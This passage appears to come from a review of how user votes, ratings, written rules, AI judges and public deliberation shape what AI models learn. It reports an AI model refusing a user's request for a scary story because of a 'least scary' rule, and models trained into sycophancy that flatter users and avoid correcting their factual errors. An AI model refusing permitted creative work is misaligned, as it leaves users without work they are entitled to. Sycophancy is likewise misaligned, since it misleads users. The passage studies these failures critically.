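Users return to these characters voluntarily, which takes more effort than pressing a button. With entertainment, wanting more is a reasonable sign that people enjoy it. A developer who ignored this could be accused of paternalism.

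But people, like Goodin's smoker, also return to things they wish they could give up. Someone may talk to a character every night because she is lonely and wish she called her sister instead. Both of Meta's measures would count those nights as successes, and none of the results in its developers' tables shows whether users were glad they spent the time.

Depth can also rise when people leave. Suppose five users each send four messages a week and another five each send 16, an average of ten. If an update drives away the first five, the average rises by 60%, to 16, although nobody writes more. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

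Engagement is evidence of what holds people's attention, but only weak evidence of what they want on reflection. A developer could ask a sample of users a month later whether they want the system to keep them talking as much as it does. If heavy users say no, their extra messages shouldn't count in the system's favour.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects judgements from people comparing models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Arena then reveals the models' names. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, with one score for each model instead of each reply. Arena says the votes have changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

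Arena doesn't select its voters, so its data reflect people's decisions to use the site and to vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar site backed by the French government, says some voters may not read both replies carefully. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from the French site and found that bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable association with winning. Arena can adjust its scores for length and formatting, but votes alone can't show how much of a preference for these features is bias.

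Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that hadn't changed. In 14 pairs of models that people often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters, identified by internet address, became harsher over time. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

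Users who give a thumbs-down, like those who vote "both are bad", judge replies against their own standard. If that standard rises in the same way, a developer who pools several years of thumbs data will mix lenient judgements with strict ones. Choices between two replies seem safer to pool. Chen and colleagues suggest having people judge some unchanged models in each period so that developers can measure the drift and subtract it.

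Developers can also try to win votes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues found some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of ten points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average.

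Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions of a model. Arena now marks a score from these tests as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes, which should remove most of the luck. New votes can't correct for a developer adapting its model to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models, so companies that test more get more data.

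### Written rules and AI judges

Developers now use written documents to limit the influence of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI starts from its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, and uses the votes to teach models how to apply it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so if OpenAI is right about what caused the GPT-4o failure, users' approval outweighed a written rule.

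Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, most recently published in January 2026. Sharma and colleagues report that developers often train on examples generated from such documents, though human feedback still plays a central role. The documents can also guide the people who check a model. OpenAI's expert testers, for instance, are model designers who know the Model Spec well and judge whether a new version of a model fits it. In Coyne's terms, they extend the judgement of the people who wrote it. The public can read and criticise published rules, and OpenAI has asked for public input on its Model Spec, but the company still decides what the document says.

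AI judges can apply a document to far more answers than people can, usually through a rubric, a list of grading criteria. But the rubric may reward the sycophancy it was meant to prevent. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers asked a language model to write rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

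The researchers trained a small model with each rubric and another with a rubric for the opposite value. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average and the second in 36.9%, and the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. A badly worded rubric can therefore introduce sycophancy without any user voting for it, though this experiment can't show how often that happens in commercial systems.

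OpenAI's two accounts don't say how much thumbs data the company used or what rule it follows when users like an answer that the Model Spec discourages. They also don't give the weights of its reward signals, so outsiders can't work out how many thumbs-up ratings it takes to override one of the company's principles. Meta's developers describe their annotators' tasks in detail but don't say how many annotators they had or how they chose them.

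## Surveys and public deliberation on what AI should learn

Votes and ratings show which replies people like, but developers have to guess why. Researchers and AI companies have therefore also used questionnaires, interviews and votes on proposed rules to ask people directly how AI systems should behave. These methods let people ask for behaviour that no chatbot has shown them. But before a reward model can learn from what people say, somebody has to turn it into judgements of particular replies, which can change the meaning.

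### Survey answers and ratings from the same people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected survey answers and ratings of chatbot replies from 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. In the survey, participants wrote a few sentences of instructions for an AI system and used a slider to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then held six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. Participants rated every reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect", continued with the model they rated highest, and later reported how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

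Participants' survey answers were only weakly correlated with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may be responsible. Another likely cause is that the later scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which left little variation to predict. The weak correlation doesn't prove that people misdescribe what they want, but survey answers still can't replace judgements of actual replies. Those judgements also have problems, since the tests found that people scored the same reply very differently.

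PRISM also shows that results depend heavily on who answers. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being rated highest against three randomly chosen others. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose models that gave the whole population higher average satisfaction than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but their choices were worse for non-white participants.

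### What people ask for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that PRISM's participants had written. They adapted a list of about 50 values from earlier research, and one researcher recorded which values each participant requested, rejected or mentioned with mixed feelings. Truthfulness was the most requested value, at 49% of participants, followed by friendliness and care at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and safety at 21%.

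Participants disagreed about some values. Of the 229 who mentioned human-like behaviour, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed feelings. Restrictions on what an AI system may say had 106 supporters and 38 opponents, some of whom called the restrictions censorship.

Participants meant different things by truthfulness, even though it looks like common ground. Most wrote only a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Of those who said more, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves. A smaller group mentioned science or peer review, and a few wanted unpopular truths that they thought AI systems were hiding. If one reply about vaccine safety reports the expert consensus and another gives critics equal space, two annotators who both want truthfulness could choose different replies. Telling them to "choose the more truthful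 answer" would not resolve the disagreement. In one PRISM conversation, a participant dismissed factually correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

People may also fail to choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained errors. In two cases, the participant had picked the response with the most errors. Two cases are too few to show a tendency, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that factual errors lower the overall scores people give less than refusals do.

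Many participants attached conditions to their requests. One wrote that an AI system "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". The survey had asked people how behaviour should vary with context, so they might have mentioned fewer conditions otherwise. If some annotators imagine an ordinary question and others imagine a user who wants a companion, their labels will conflict even if they agree on the rule. A developer could show annotators the same two replies after two prompts, only one of which asks for a human tone. If their choices change between the prompts, the reward model can learn the condition instead of averaging over it.

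The percentages are rough. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and her agreement with the first had a kappa of 0.49. An AI model agreed with the first researcher at a kappa of 0.51 over the whole dataset. If two coders each find a value in 22% of answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that the second finds it in only about 61% of the answers where the first did. The order of the values between 18% and 23% is therefore unreliable, though truthfulness has a large lead. If a developer has a language model turn such answers into training labels, the labels will also depend on how the model interprets sentences that the two researchers often interpreted differently.

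Participants may also have cared about things they didn't mention in their open answers, which averaged 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind. When the same participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness directly, the averages were between 86 and 89 out of 100, so many people who cared about accuracy evidently didn't think to mention it. Open answers are good for discovering concerns that a developer has missed, but counting how often each concern appears is a poor way to decide how much weight to give it.

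### Offering answers that differ

People can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and all the replies offer secular comfort. An annotator who would have liked a reference to her faith must still pick one of them, and her label won't record that preference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested how often this is a problem. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies to each. For most prompts, two of the replies favoured contrasting values, either traditional and secular or security and self-expression. The other two were a balanced reply and an ordinary one from a Llama model. 21 language models also answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o placed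 their answers on the same scales.

People in every country differed widely, while the models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive end. The researchers calculated that the models' answers matched only 41% of people's scores. This probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because each person's score came from far fewer prompts than each model's. For example, if a person's score on one scale came from seven choices, choosing at random among the three prepared replies would put that score below 0.35 or above 0.65 (out of 1) about a quarter of the time.

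A training experiment provides stronger evidence. Using PRISM's prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o label which replies best expressed a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on the original replies, which came from 21 different models, expressed the value hardly more often than before. The researchers then told a single model to write four replies that "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on those replies beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o labelled both sets, so the difference came from the replies themselves. The experiment shows that models can learn a value from such data, but because no people labelled these replies, it doesn't show which values human annotators would choose to teach.

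The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained 44% of their choices. A developer can therefore see how people divide on a question and read some of their reasons. But the model that writes the replies still determines which values appear. In the tests, 40% of sets had no traditional reply even when the model was asked for diversity, compared with 85% when it wasn't.

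### A constitution by public vote

Instead of collecting judgements of replies, a developer can ask the public for principles and have an AI judge apply them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did this in a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot studies without this screening had produced many unusable answers.
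2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules through Polis, an online platform. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. Participants contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered hateful or irrelevant, and 275 remained.
3. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. It then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

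   consensus = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2)

4. The researchers kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions beginning "Choose the response that…" or similar.
5. They trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, but that is only partly right. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group if both agree equally. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one scores 0.57 and fails, although 83% of all participants favour it. The rule protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough for the software to detect, so it gives no special protection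 to, say, 30 people with disabilities whose votes otherwise resemble everyone else's.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. People may disagree as much about what "impartial" means as about what "truthful" means, since some PRISM participants who complained of bias objected to a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others to a white, male, Eurocentric one.

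The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the first model explained why it wasn't, while the other said it had no view.

A principle can go wrong when a model applies it. The public's constitution, for example, included an instruction to choose the "least scary" response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the other model wrote one. Participants had voted on general statements without seeing how a model would apply them, and those who voted for this rule probably didn't mean that a chatbot should refuse to write horror stories on request.

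Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. The lower bias scores are therefore evidence that the public's constitution had an effect, but not that the model does what the public asked.

### Public input on OpenAI's rules

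OpenAI derived principles from people's judgments of particular replies. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, scored grading criteria and wrote their own. The researchers had generated three of the replies to represent different opinions about the best answer.

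An AI system built on GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI admits that the AI ranker had already learned from human preferences, so the agreement isn't an independent endorsement of the rules. The average would also be the same whether everyone disagreed on a fifth of the rankings or a fifth of the participants disagreed on all of them.

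The researchers turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the rules in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the AI ranker's judgements closer to those of participants. In the other, a researcher read the judgements and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical.

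The change was therefore to a document, and OpenAI reports no comparison of models trained before and after it. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, and people who rank replies don't necessarily endorse the rule that a researcher infers from their rankings. OpenAI gives the example of participants who judge erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI might be right to reject a permissive rule for that reason, but participants could have weighed the risk themselves if the company had told them about it. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI used their judgements as evidence and kept the authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

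### Interviews about values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticise public constitutions for being vague. They cite the instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which nobody could oppose but which hardly helps in choosing between two replies. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, aims to find out what people attend to in a specific situation.

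One paper tested a way to elicit values from 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked what an AI system should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices the participant had made and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. In the paper's examples, a participant who supports abortion rights concludes that the AI should help the girl decide without imposing an agenda, and one who defers to religious authority concludes that it should help her find people with more life experience.

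GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. It gives more weight to arrows from values that rank highly. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had considered an abortion, ranked at the top under PageRank but not in a simple vote count.

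After seeing their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% of participants thought its position was fair. But the method produces some of this agreement by design. It excludes political positions from what counts as a value, and Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the instructions for the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom. They concede that a convincing story might sway people. They could have measured this by showing half the participants a story with the change reversed.

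The disagreement that the interview sets aside can also return when someone labels replies. A chatbot can respect the girl's autonomy and also suggest that she talk to an older relative. People still disagree about whether it should tell her where to find a clinic, and neither value determines that. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't show how such a model would handle these cases.

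### Moral or self-regarding answers

These exercises asked people to think about different things:

| Exercise | What participants judged | Whose interests the task brings to mind |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM ratings | Replies to their own messages | Mostly their own |
| PRISM instructions | How an AI system should behave | Their own and other people's |
| OpenAI's rankings | Prepared replies to prepared prompts | Other people's, though participants ranked by their own preference |
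| Votes on Polis | Rules for a widely used chatbot | Everyone's |
| Moral graph elicitation | Advice to another person | That person's |

People plausibly express more moral preferences when they vote on rules than when they rate replies to their own questions. Participants on Polis read that the chatbot would be widely used and should reflect the public's values. PRISM's open question was less specific. Some people asked for slang or for answers that matched their own religion, while others wanted AI to protect humanity.

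But people can answer a question about everyone for reasons that aren't moral. A vote for "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" doesn't show the voter's motive, just as a preference label doesn't show the labeler's. Everybody in these exercises also knew their own position, unlike participants behind the veil of ignorance.

No published study seems to have compared how people vote on rules with how the same people rate replies for their own use. A homeowner might vote for a rule that chatbots should present both sides, then prefer a reply that argues against a property tax. A developer that found many such people would have to decide whether to train the reward model on their votes or their choices. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that ordinary comparisons don't let annotators separate a personal preference from their view of the public good. Developers could fix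 that at modest cost by asking annotators for both judgements on a sample of replies.

### Whether group divisions narrow

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI agreed on most statements, and a typical vote split about 87 to 13. But they voted without discussion and the researchers measured their opinions only once, so the project found existing agreement and can't show that divisions narrowed. The resulting constitution also left out what people disagreed about. Neither the statement that AI should put the common good first nor the opposing statement about individual liberty had enough support in both groups to be included. The constitution therefore doesn't address that conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to make such trade-offs itself.

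Participants in moral graph elicitation didn't meet either, although 75% said they had gained respect for the others. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, provide better evidence on how opinions change. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), such polls can substantially reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to identity. Deliberation may therefore reduce polarisation over the details of a property tax, but there is less reason to expect it to change opinions that people hold out of loyalty to a group.

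A narrower range of opinions after discussion isn't always an improvement. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion brought the most extreme opinions in each group closer together, especially when an AI system had guided people's reflection beforehand. Yet individuals moved almost the same total distance from their original opinions with and without AI guidance. People at the extremes may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may have given in to the others. A developer could check by asking them again privately some weeks later.

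*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested whether language models can simulate public deliberation, which could save developers time. It compared simulated citizens with the panel in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Even when given real respondents' survey records, the simulated citizens reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how they changed. Having them debate did not consistently bring their opinions closer to the real panel's than having each one reflect alone.
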